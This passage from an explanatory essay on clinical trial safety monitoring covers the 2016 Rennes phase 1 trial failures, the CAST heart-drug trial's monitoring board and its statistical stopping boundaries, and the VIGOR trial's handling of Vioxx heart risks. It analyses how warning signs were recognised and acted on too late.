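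The protocol also had a weak rule for pausing dose increases. It required a pause if at least four of the eight volunteers in a cohort had "severe" adverse events of the same kind, meaning events that kept them from their normal activities. Since two of the eight took a placebo, this could mean four of the six people on the drug. The protocol set no threshold for "serious" events, meaning those that threaten life or require a hospital stay. It also did not specify when Biotrial should stop giving the drug to a cohort partway through its ten days. At least one other protocol for a drug of the same class provided for a pause after a serious event.

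### From Sunday morning to Monday afternoon

The eight volunteers in the 50-milligram cohort took their first pills on Wednesday 6 January 2016. The trouble began on Sunday, the fifth day.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, about 09:00 | One volunteer has a minor symptom that does not suggest a problem in the nervous system. |
| About 11:00 | A doctor finds a different minor symptom that, in hindsight, might have suggested one. It has gone an hour later. |
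| 15:00–16:00 | The doctor sees him walking about but does not examine him. |
| About 18:30 | Other volunteers alert the staff. The doctor who has just come on duty finds alarming signs. |
| 20:23 | The on-call investigator asks for his transfer to the university hospital. |
| 20:40 | The on-call investigator tells the doctor who will give Monday's doses about the transfer. |
| 21:28 | The hospital registers him. |
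| Monday, 05:12 | He scores 14 on the Glasgow scale of consciousness, where 15 is normal and 3 the lowest. |
| 07:30 | The hospital has called its junior neurologist back to see him. |
| About 07:55 | Biotrial's night doctor tells the morning doctor that he refused to take the volunteer back overnight. |
| From 08:00 | Biotrial gives the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. |
| About 09:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the emergency department for news. |
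| 09:56 | The volunteer's score has fallen to 8. |
| Afternoon | Bial and Biotrial agree to suspend dosing. |

The problem was already visible at Biotrial. The doctor who gave the Monday doses had known for more than eleven hours that a volunteer was in hospital, and Biotrial's own transfer letter mentioned a possible link with the drug. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected him to come back, that the hospital had not called, and that nobody had asked themselves the question. The hospital had talked of returning him if his brain scan was normal, but the night doctor refused because he did not think Biotrial could monitor the man properly. That concern was also a reason for caution about the other volunteers.

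The team did not yet know whether the sick volunteer had been taking the drug or the placebo. Six of the eight volunteers were on the drug. That alone made the odds three to one that he was too, and they were higher because healthy volunteers rarely fall gravely ill by chance. The protocol allowed Biotrial to look up his treatment in an emergency, and Biotrial did so early on Monday afternoon, when the hospital asked.

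By Friday the five other volunteers on the drug had also gone into hospital. Four had serious neurological problems and the fifth had no symptoms. The first man died. The four who fell ill had already taken five doses before Monday, so stopping the drug that morning might not have prevented their illness. The inspectors also criticised Biotrial for not increasing its neurological checks on the others after it suspended dosing.

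### Missing rules and broken rules in Rennes

The inspectors found three major failings. Biotrial had not asked about the sick man's condition before it dosed the other volunteers, and it had not told them about him or asked whether they still consented. The two companies also took too long to inform ANSM, which did not hear until Thursday 14 January, three days after the suspension.

Biotrial rejected these findings. It argued that French rules obliged the hospital's doctors to keep it informed, that it had no significant new medical information at eight o'clock, and that no law required fresh consent after every adverse event. The first objection seems weak. By phoning the hospital, Biotrial would have learned that the man had not improved overnight and that the hospital had called its neurologist back. It would not have learned that his score would fall to 8, which the hospital recorded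 later. The inspectors replied that Biotrial could hardly rely on having no new information when they were faulting it for not asking.

The objections about rules are stronger. The inspectors agreed that the regulations did not state when an investigator must interrupt a trial, and they found no procedure for this situation among the many Biotrial had written. They based their first finding on the general duty to put participants' interests first. They had a stronger basis on consent, because Biotrial's information letter had promised volunteers any significant new information, and the inspectors read French law as requiring renewed consent. The law also required new safety facts to be reported "without delay", but the inspectors conceded that the regulations were vague on this point, and the contract between Bial and Biotrial did not make clear who should report.

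The Rennes trial therefore failed mainly at the third step. The people running it knew of the first sign but did not recognise it as a reason to stop. Both Bial and Biotrial had the power to halt dosing, and once they decided to, they did so the same day. Neither the ethics committee nor ANSM could have intervened in time, because neither knew about the sign.

The inspectors did not fault the authorisation, though they regretted that neither body had questioned the plan for raising doses. In February 2016, ANSM's expert committee had likewise concluded that the animal studies were sufficient to begin testing in people, according to ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016). By March the committee thought that the harm went beyond the drug's intended effect on FAAH and that the molecule itself was most likely involved. So the drug had been approved honestly and lawfully, but its danger appeared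 only at the fifth repeated dose level, and the protocol had no instructions for the first night when anyone could see it.

### What changed afterwards

After Gelsinger's death, reforms in the United States focused on checking that researchers followed their protocols. The FDA increased its inspections of gene therapy investigators and extended inspections of ongoing studies to all the biological products its biologics centre regulates. The university made training compulsory, initially hired an independent company to monitor trials, and set up an office that checks consent, adverse-event reports and compliance in high-risk studies. The university had four ethics boards with a staff of five in 1999, and eight with a staff of 23 by 2008.

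In France, the health minister gave Biotrial a month to submit an action plan or lose its permission to run phase 1 trials at the site, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. She also ordered inspections of every authorised trial centre that year. The inspectors had found that 55 of the 72 drug protocols that the Rennes trial's ethics committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015 came from Biotrial. They worried that this familiarity could make the committee less vigilant. French legislators wanted to assign protocols to committees at random.

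In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on first trials in people, and the new version took effect in February 2018. The agency had issued the original in 2007, after a drug trial in London left six volunteers gravely ill. Under the revision, sponsors should define stopping rules in the protocol, including a stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug. In Rennes, that rule would have applied on Sunday night, since Biotrial's doctors had already noted a possible link.

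It is much harder to show that any of these reforms prevented deaths. Staff numbers and inspections measure effort, and disasters in first trials are too rare for their number to show whether the reforms worked. The disasters in London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016 suggest a rate of very roughly one a decade in Europe. If they happen at random at that rate, a decade has about a 37 percent chance of passing without one even if nothing has improved. A better test would be to find the trials in which a participant's reaction met a written stopping rule and check whether anyone received another dose before the required review. The Philadelphia trial would have failed that test, although its protocol already required a halt after a single severe reaction.

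## The CAST heart-drug trial: a monitoring board that stopped a harmful treatment

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. All of them had already had a heart attack, and the harm could be seen only by comparing the number of deaths in two groups, whereas the trials in Philadelphia and Rennes had warning signs in individual patients. In April 1989 CAST's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs being tested because those two had more than doubled the death rate. The board had first seen a very uneven count of deaths seven months earlier but had taken no action.

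### The belief behind the trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats that start too early in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation. This chaotic rhythm kills within minutes unless someone restores a normal one. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that frequent extra beats were associated with a death rate about four times as high. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. The FDA had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and during the 1980s doctors also began giving them to people with few or no symptoms. In April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

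The doctors were relying on a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A portable heart monitor can show within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but showing whether the drug prevents deaths takes thousands of patients and several years. The surrogate can mislead in two ways. The extra beats may be a sign of a badly damaged heart and not the cause of death, so suppressing them would not repair the damage. Or the drug may suppress the beats but have another, dangerous effect. Some cardiologists suspected that these drugs could themselves set off fibrillation, and earlier trials had not shown that they saved lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' ability to cause abnormal rhythms.

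A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the beats, and found no major toxicity. The study was not designed to compare death rates, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored a full trial. Investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and expected 11 percent of those on placebo to die suddenly over three years. If the drugs cut that rate by 30 percent, the trial would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the reduction.

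Before randomization, each patient tried one or more of the drugs until doctors found one that suppressed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Patients for whom no drug worked left the study. The trial then randomly assigned each remaining patient to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. This design favored the theory, because it compared only patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. The trial had trouble recruiting. According to Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, some experts thought it unethical because half of these patients would go without a drug that suppressed their arrhythmia.

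### A boundary for harm

The investigators had designed CAST to test only whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths. They proposed a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, under which more deaths on the drugs would have counted only as a failure to show benefit. They argued that proving harm was not the trial's purpose and that a monitoring board would probably not let the trial run long enough to prove it.

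The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and asked for two changes. The first was a stricter test for claiming a benefit. The proposed test required a difference between groups of about 1.64 standard errors, a unit based on how much the difference would vary by chance. The board raised this to 1.96, the usual standard for a trial that tests for both benefit and harm. This reduced the chance of detecting a real benefit from 90 percent to about 85 percent.

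The second change was a matching boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman place it with the first change, while *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides on the trial, dates its approval to September 1988, just before the board looked at any results. In both accounts, the board set the boundary before seeing any data. If the members had chosen a threshold after seeing the deaths, critics could have accused them of fitting it to the result they wanted. DeMets and Friedman admit that the board did not expect to need the harm boundary.

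*Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, describes another trial that began with a one-sided question, as CAST did. It tested the drug daclizumab for a complication of transplants and ended early because more patients died on the drug than on placebo.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

A monitoring board needs a special boundary because it tests the results several times, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and a statistician tests for a difference once, at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. Adding a test halfway through raises it to 8.3 percent. The University of Washington slides give 14.2 percent for five equally spaced looks, 19.3 percent for ten and 24.8 percent for twenty. These figures cover false alarms in both directions, so five looks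 carry about a 7 percent chance of wrongly finding harm. Five separate experiments would have a 22.6 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of at least one false alarm. Five looks at one trial carry less risk because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

The early remedy was to fix the number of looks in advance, space them evenly and require stronger evidence at each. But boards meet on calendar dates, and the number of deaths between meetings varies. The board of an earlier heart trial of the drug propranolol ran into this problem around 1980. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, recount how it led them to devise the alpha-spending function. Alpha is the total chance of a false alarm that the planners are willing to accept. The function sets how much of that total the board may have used by each point in the trial.

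In a trial that counts deaths, the statistician measures progress by the information fraction, t, which is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. At each look at the data, the function allows a little more of the total error, and the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of first crossing it by luck at that look equals the new allowance. An extra meeting uses part of the allowance but does not invalidate the method, provided the board does not time its meetings to catch a favourable result.

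Pawitan and Hallstrom published an account of CAST's statistical monitoring in 1990. The function, as the University of Washington slides give it, was

α*(t) = 0.0125t while t is less than 1, and α*(1) = 0.025.

Half of the permitted 2.5 percent became available during the trial, in proportion to the deaths and cardiac arrests recorded, and the other half only at the end. The boundary for harm used the same function.

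This choice mattered because CAST had reached only 16 percent of its expected events when its board recommended stopping. Many trials use a function modelled on the work of the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, which allows almost no error early on, when results are least stable. DeMets and Lan describe CAST's function as similar but less conservative at the start. After 5 percent of the expected events, CAST's threshold was 3.22 standard errors, while the standard O'Brien–Fleming function would have put it at about 10. After 16 percent, the thresholds were 2.97 and about 5.5, and CAST's result fell far short of the O'Brien–Fleming threshold.

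### September 1988: 3 against 19

The board first looked at outcome data on 16 September 1988. By then the clinics had randomized 1,147 patients, about a quarter of the target. Three of the 576 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of the 571 in the other. The members did not know which group was taking the drugs, because they had decided in January to review results under coded labels to stay objective. They could ask for the key at any time.

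A rough calculation shows how unusual this split was. If the drugs made no difference, each event would be equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a coin. With a events in one group and b in the other, the difference a − b would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(a+b). So the size of the difference in standard errors is approximately

(a − b)/√(a + b).

For 19 and 3, this is 16/√22, or 3.4. The full calculation, which also uses the times of the events, gave 3.43. Both exceed the threshold of 3.22. By comparison, 22 coin tosses would give three or fewer heads about once in 2,300 attempts.

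The board concluded that it would not stop the trial, whichever group was taking the drugs. If the group with three events was on the drugs, 22 events were too few to establish a benefit, particularly as CAST was meant to study long-term use. If that group was on placebo, the results had come so early that they might not persuade doctors to change their practice. The members stayed blinded and planned to meet again in six months. According to Proschan and colleagues, the members believed that the group with three events was taking the drugs, but it was actually the placebo group.

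The University of Washington slides use this case to argue against blinding monitoring boards at all. Members who cannot see which group is which have to rely on what they already believe, and this board shared the general belief that the drugs worked. Blinding probably did not change the decision about stopping, since the members had considered both possibilities, but it likely made them act less urgently. If the board had known the 19 were on the drugs, it would have had a much stronger reason to ask for fresh data before the spring.

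Coded labels also encouraged the members to require equally strong evidence of benefit and harm. But patients have much more to lose when a board waits for proof of harm than when it waits for proof of benefit. A harmful drug may kill patients who keep taking it during the delay, whereas patients who stay on a placebo may miss out on a better treatment.

### What the late reports changed

The September count was incomplete because clinics were slow to send in their reports, and some deaths were not yet in the database. DeMets and Friedman report that a complete count would have been 10 on placebo and 22 on the drugs. Seven of the ten missing events were in the placebo group.

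| Sudden deaths and cardiac arrests | Placebo | Drugs | Approximate difference in standard errors | Threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | 3 | 19 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| September 1988, with late reports | 10 | 22 | 2.12 | about 3.1 |
| April 1989 | 13 | 35 | 3.18 | 2.97 |

Including the late reports reduces the difference from 3.4 standard errors to 2.1, well short of the threshold. A split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 40. It was still a bad sign, but a board that checks many trials several times each will fairly often see such trends in harmless treatments.

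If the board had followed its boundary in September, it would have recommended ending the trial, and much of its evidence would then have disappeared. DeMets and Friedman call this "a very awkward situation". Doctors who already believed in the drugs would have had good reason to ignore the result, and it might have been hard to persuade anyone to run the trial again. The statistical method could not have prevented this, because an alpha-spending function limits only the false alarms that arise from chance and is reliable only if the count is correct.

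An ethics board that saw only the combined figures would have had reason to think the trial was safer than planned. Patients on placebo were dying less often than the investigators had predicted, and by April the statisticians had cut their forecast of events by the end of the trial from 425 to 300. Routine side effects would not have alerted the board either, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on placebo as on encainide and flecainide.

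### The decision to stop two drugs

The trial's coordinating centre, which was not blinded, summarised the data every month. In late January 1989 it told the NHLBI that the difference between the groups had become more extreme, and on 13 February it showed the institute updated tables with the groups identified. The board learned of the change, and which group was which, in a conference call on 2 March. DeMets and Friedman give this sequence, but the University of Washington slides and Proschan and colleagues date the unblinding to April.

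The members did not recommend stopping during the call. They asked the coordinating centre to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths, so that the September problem would not recur. Staff also analysed the pills for mislabelling and found that the labels were correct. The two groups had been similar at the start, and the excess of deaths appeared across different kinds of patient.

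When the board met on 16 and 17 April, the difference for all three drugs together had crossed the boundary for harm. Some members were still reluctant to believe it and argued that the difference arose because unusually few patients were dying on placebo, not because the drugs were killing patients. Death rates are often low in trials because the people who join them are often healthier than other patients. But this could not explain a difference between the groups, because the trial had assigned patients to them at random. Whatever made the placebo group healthy should have made the drug group equally healthy.

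Most of the events had occurred among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among the 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7 percent) and 22 among the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent), after an average of ten months. This was roughly one additional death for every 22 patients treated. The estimated death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.5. The approximation gives 34/√78, or 3.85 standard errors. This figure is not directly comparable with the boundary, which applied to sudden deaths and cardiac arrests on all three drugs, but it was reassuring that the more inclusive count also showed more harm on the drugs.

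The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. It told the NHLBI the same day, and the lead investigators heard the next day. The NHLBI, which sponsored the trial, was a government institute with no drug to sell, so it probably found the advice easier to accept than a manufacturer would have.

More late reports arrived after the decision, but this time they barely weakened the evidence. The final count of deaths and cardiac arrests from any cause was 63 on the two drugs and 26 on placebo. All of these patients had responded well to the drugs by the surrogate measure. Doctors were right that the extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

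### Why the boundary was advisory

The board had called its harm boundary "advisory" because it did not want to decide on the number alone. A board might reasonably stop a trial before the results reach the boundary, for instance if a similar drug had just proved dangerous elsewhere. It might also continue after they cross it, if the data were unreliable. The September count and the March checks both illustrate the second case.

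Proschan and colleagues give a further reason to treat harm differently from benefit. Patients volunteer to help find out whether a treatment works, and few would join a trial meant to prove that it harms them. The boundary for harm therefore only has to protect patients from unacceptable risk, and doesn't have to support a scientific claim as the boundary for benefit does. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, make a partial exception for treatments already in wide use, because weak evidence of harm may not change what doctors do.

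CAST was an extreme example of this conflict. If the board stopped the trial too early, its own patients would be safe, but doctors might keep prescribing the drugs to everyone else. If 20,000 of the 200,000 people taking the drugs resembled the trial's patients and faced the same added risk, the drugs would kill about 930 of them in ten months, compared with a few dozen in the trial. Leaving trial patients on a suspect drug to convince outsiders is uncomfortable, and Proschan and colleagues hold that a board's first responsibility is to the people in its own trial. But the members also cared whether anyone would believe them, because many more people outside the trial could die.

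When a boundary is only advisory, a board can always find a reason to wait. A fixed rule would have been harder to evade, though the Philadelphia team disregarded one. Delay was harder for CAST's board to justify in April because it had written down its threshold before seeing any deaths. Members who wanted to attribute the difference in deaths to the low placebo death rate had to argue against a standard they had already accepted.

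### Telling everyone else

The NHLBI and the FDA warned doctors and the public at the same time, and on 26 April the story was on the front page of *The New York Times*. Patients telephoned their doctors, who often knew only what was in the newspaper. Maloney describes the anger this caused. The Ohio State Medical Association took up an emergency resolution asking government agencies to inform physicians before releasing such important health news. The agencies thought that warning doctors separately would have taken several months and might have led to deaths.

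The agencies seem to have had the better argument, because patients were taking the drugs every day and the scientific report did not appear until August. But stop authority applied only to the trial, where the NHLBI could end the drugs' use within days. For everyone else, the FDA and the manufacturers could only change the approved uses and urge doctors to contact their patients. Both drugs remained available for immediately life-threatening rhythm disorders, which CAST had not studied.

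Doctors still use flecainide for some disorders that start above the ventricles, in patients without other heart disease. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 such patients on flecainide with 154 from another clinic, which found no significant difference in survival over six years. This is weak evidence of safety because the comparison was small and not randomized, but CAST's result does not by itself show that the drug is dangerous for these patients.

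### Moricizine and the missing control group

In April 1989 the board recommended that the trial continue as CAST-II, comparing moricizine alone with placebo. Moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other drugs, so only 272 patients had been in that part of the trial, and the few deaths among them slightly favoured the drug. It also differed chemically from the other drugs.

The board also had the investigators correct a flaw in the original design. In the first trial, everyone took an active drug during the weeks before randomization, while doctors looked for one that worked. More patients seemed to die in this period than expected, but there was no placebo group to compare them with, and those who died never entered the main comparison. The design would therefore have hidden a risk that was highest in the first days. CAST-II randomly assigned patients to moricizine or placebo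 for the first two weeks as well.

The investigators also sought patients at higher risk of serious rhythm disorders, enrolling them between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. They changed the statistical plan to allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding harm but only a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding benefit, so the board could stop the trial for harm on weaker evidence than before.

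In April 1991 the board, again using coded labels, saw 12 sudden deaths in one group and three in the other during the two-week phase. This time the members immediately asked for the key to the labels. All 12 patients, including the six who had died most recently, had been on moricizine. By the approximation, the difference between the groups was 2.3 standard errors, which did not cross the boundary, and there was no clear difference in the longer main phase. The board voted to continue the trial and to meet again in three months.

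By the July meeting, three more patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the two-week phase and none on placebo. The difference was now statistically significant, even after adjusting for repeated looks at the data, and the chance that the main phase would eventually show a benefit had dropped below 10 percent. The board recommended stopping. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives the excess of deaths in the first 14 days as the reason. The final count for that period was 17 on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

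The board had learned from the first trial, since it unblinded at once and set an early date for its next meeting. Still, the case for stopping seems stronger in April 1991 than in September 1988. Two drugs with the same purpose had already proved deadly, and the chance of a benefit in the main phase was below 30 percent. DeMets, Pocock and Julian argue that bad results from a related trial can greatly strengthen a worrying trend. But the estimate for moricizine was very imprecise, and the board had been wrong before about which treatment to suspect.

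### How long recognition took

The first sign in the main trial reached the board on 16 September 1988, although the true difference at that time was smaller than it looked. The NHLBI, which had the authority to stop the trial, saw the results with the treatment groups identified 150 days later, on 13 February 1989. The board saw them in a conference call after 167 days and recommended stopping after 213. The detection lag was between five and seven months, depending on whether one counts to the NHLBI's first view of the evidence or to its acceptance of the board's conclusion. Checking took up most of the 46 days between the conference call and the recommendation.

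The wait and the checks could both have been shorter if clinics had reported deaths within days. The board would have had a reliable count in September and would not have needed a special search in March. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a board must be in place before a trial starts and that data must not arrive months late. They also note that waiting for a quarter of the expected events before the first look would have exposed patients to unnecessary harm. In CAST, a quarter was 75 events, and there were 48 at the April meeting.

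Stopping in September would probably have been a mistake, given the evidence then available. Other trials have had early trends about as bad as CAST's corrected count and ended well. In ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, there were more early deaths in the treated group, by two standard errors, yet the final results in 16,000 patients showed a 15 percent reduction in mortality. In MUSTT, another trial of treatment for rhythm disorders, nine of the first 12 deaths and cardiac arrests were in the treated group, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. Its board knew what had happened in CAST and, after tense discussions, let the trial continue. The treatment proved beneficial. These examples show that a difference of two standard errors was not enough to condemn a treatment, but they are a biased sample, because people remember dramatic reversals. DeMets, Pocock and Julian say that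 complete reversals are uncommon.

Proschan and colleagues report that critics in 1989 accused the board both of stopping too early and of stopping too late, and that nearly everyone now thinks the timing was right. That verdict is reasonable for the April decision but a little generous to the board's conduct in September. The members could have asked for the treatment codes and an immediate search for missing reports without stopping the trial. They would have found 22 events on the drugs and 10 on placebo, which was good reason to meet again within weeks. Between that corrected count and the one in April, 13 more patients on the drugs died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three on placebo. Closer monitoring might have prevented some of the roughly ten excess events on the drugs, though the board would still have had to see several of them before the evidence was strong enough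 to act on.

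## When monitoring boards judge wrongly: the Vioxx trial and trials ended early for benefit

In November 1999, the monitoring board of VIGOR, a large trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, saw an imbalance in heart problems. CAST's board had first seen a similar imbalance in deaths eleven years earlier. VIGOR's board let the trial run to its end, and Vioxx stayed on the market for almost five more years. Boards can also make the opposite mistake of ending a trial because of good early results, which tend to make a treatment look better than it is.

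### A trial designed around the stomach

Vioxx (rofecoxib) relieves pain by blocking COX-2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen also block a related enzyme, COX-1, which protects the stomach lining, so people who take them for years can develop ulcers and bleeding. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had started the VIGOR trial that January to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and hoped to remove the standard stomach warning from its label.

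The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took naproxen. There was no placebo group because all the patients needed a regular painkiller. *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, by the FDA reviewer Li, describes one planned interim analysis, with a stopping boundary for ulcers, bleeding and similar events in the upper gut, but no boundary for heart problems.

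COX-1 helps blood platelets clump together, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clumping. In theory, a drug that blocks only COX-2 might therefore make clots more likely and endanger the heart. Merck acknowledged this possibility in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), its briefing for a public hearing on VIGOR.

Accounts differ on how well the trial was prepared for heart problems. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues wrote in the BMJ in 2007 that VIGOR began without a standard procedure for collecting information on them and without a cardiologist on its monitoring board. According to Merck's briefing, an independent committee was already classifying possible clots for the whole Vioxx programme before VIGOR started. Both accounts could be largely right. The committee could decide whether a reported event was a clot, but the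 trial also needed a plan for comparing the two groups. VIGOR seems to have lacked one, because its board had to ask Merck for one in December 1999.

### What the board saw in late 1999

Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, chaired the five-member board. *Timeline* (2007), a chronology by the US broadcaster NPR, describes the board's meetings. In October 1999 the members learned that patients on Vioxx were having fewer ulcers and less bleeding. In November they mainly discussed heart problems. By November 1, 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The minutes noted that "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." The board voted to continue the trial and meet again in a month.

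For VIGOR, the approximation used for CAST, the difference divided by the square root of the total, gives 38/√120, or about 3.5 standard errors. CAST's board saw a difference of 3.4 standard errors in September 1988, from only 22 events. That board recommended stopping two drugs on the basis of 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, so the numbers in VIGOR weren't small by the standards of trial monitoring.

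The VIGOR board had some reasons for caution. Its count combined deaths with heart problems that patients survived, and deaths alone never clearly differed between the two drugs. By the end of the trial there were 22 on Vioxx and 15 on naproxen, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors. Boards also check many kinds of adverse event. If a board checks 50 unrelated kinds and the drugs are equally safe, it has about a 2.5 percent chance of finding a difference of 3.5 standard errors in at least one of them. But there was already a theoretical reason to suspect heart problems in particular, so the difference could not be treated as just one of 50 unrelated results.

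At the December meeting, the risk of death or serious heart problems was still twice as high on Vioxx. The board again voted to continue and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results before the trial ended. Several experts NPR interviewed in 2006, including the cardiologist Eric Topol, thought the board should have stopped the trial, though they were judging in hindsight.

Stopping the trial would have protected the patients still taking Vioxx, but it would have ended the trial only about three months early. Merck had the full results in March 2000 and gave them to the FDA that year, yet the agency did not change the drug's label until April 2002. The board can be blamed for a few months of the delay, but Merck and the FDA were responsible for most of the rest.

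### Whether naproxen protected the heart

The board later told NPR that it could not tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart, naproxen was protecting it, or both. The second explanation is plausible because aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, and naproxen blocks COX-1 too. If naproxen worked like a daily aspirin, Vioxx would look dangerous by comparison even if it had no effect on the heart.

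Merck presented several kinds of evidence for this in its 2001 briefing. Laboratory studies showed that naproxen suppressed platelets throughout the interval between doses, while other painkillers did so more weakly or briefly. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR had more bruises and nosebleeds, as one would expect if their blood clotted less easily. In eight earlier trials with 5,435 arthritis patients, Merck found no significant difference in clots between Vioxx and either a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen.

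The main difficulty with the naproxen explanation is the size of the effect. The final count of heart attacks was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 80 percent of the heart attacks expected in its group. The Physicians' Health Study, a large American trial in healthy men, found that aspirin reduced heart attacks by 44 percent. If naproxen were that effective and Vioxx had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 30. Naproxen therefore probably did not explain the whole difference, though it could have.

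The board had weaker evidence than this in 1999. For naproxen's benefits to explain the count of 79 against 41, the drug would have had to cut deaths and serious heart problems by 48 percent, which is close to aspirin's effect on heart attacks in that one study. But the count also included deaths from other causes, which aspirin does much less to prevent, so the explanation was still generous to Vioxx. Curt Furberg, one of the experts NPR consulted, also pointed out that nobody had shown naproxen protects the heart.

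Even without settling the cause, the board could see that patients on Vioxx were faring worse than they would have on naproxen. It had to weigh that against the drug's benefit to the stomach. By the end of the trial, 16 patients on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen had had a perforation, an obstruction or major bleeding in the upper gut. The rates in Merck's briefing imply about 45 serious clotting events on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen. Vioxx was therefore associated with 21 fewer of these gut complications and about 26 more clotting events. Some patients, especially those with a history of ulcers, might have accepted that exchange, but they could not do so knowingly while only the board and a Merck statistician had the figures.

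A comparison with placebo could separate the two explanations, because a placebo cannot protect the heart. In Merck's placebo-controlled trial of Vioxx for preventing bowel polyps, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the polyp trial's monitoring board recommended ending it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. The result showed that Vioxx itself was harmful, but did not rule out some benefit from naproxen. The ADAPT trial, which compared placebo with naproxen and with a COX-2 drug other than Vioxx in older people, might have helped answer that question. But it ended early amid the alarm over these drugs, and Nissen judged that its data could not be reliably interpreted.

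There might have been enough evidence of Vioxx's heart risk much sooner. Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009) describes research that found an association between Vioxx and heart risk in trial data available by December 2000. The detection lag is hard to state as one number because people at Merck and the FDA knew of the imbalance in 2000 but disagreed about what it meant. The withdrawal came four years and ten months after the board's November 1999 meeting. By then, an estimated 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, and researchers writing in *The Lancet* estimated that it had caused 88,000 heart attacks in the United States, 38,000 of them fatal.

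### The cut-off date

Merck first resisted the board's request for an analysis plan, wanting to wait and combine VIGOR's heart results with those of other studies. Weinblatt insisted on an immediate analysis, and in February 2000 they compromised. Merck would count heart problems reported by 10 February, although patients would keep taking the drugs into March and Merck would count stomach problems for longer.

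Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks that were left out of the trial's main paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) set out the figures with and without these heart attacks. They relied on a company memo, obtained by subpoena, which showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

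| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.4 to 17.4 |
| With the three omitted | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.7 to 20.1 |

Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, defended the omission in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He argued that the cut-off was fixed before the analysis and that researchers should not change such rules afterwards. He put the gap between the two cut-offs at about two weeks, while the editors put it at a month. He also noted that a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and that the extra heart attacks had been public since February 2001, when the FDA released the data.

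Schnitzer is right about the ratio, because the two ranges overlap almost entirely. His point about fixed rules is weaker, because a rule protects against bias if the people who choose it haven't seen the results, and Weinblatt had been looking at them since the autumn. The unequal dates also favoured Vioxx, because the paper counted the drug's benefits to the stomach for longer than its harms to the heart. The earlier date excluded about 14 percent of the patients' time on Vioxx.

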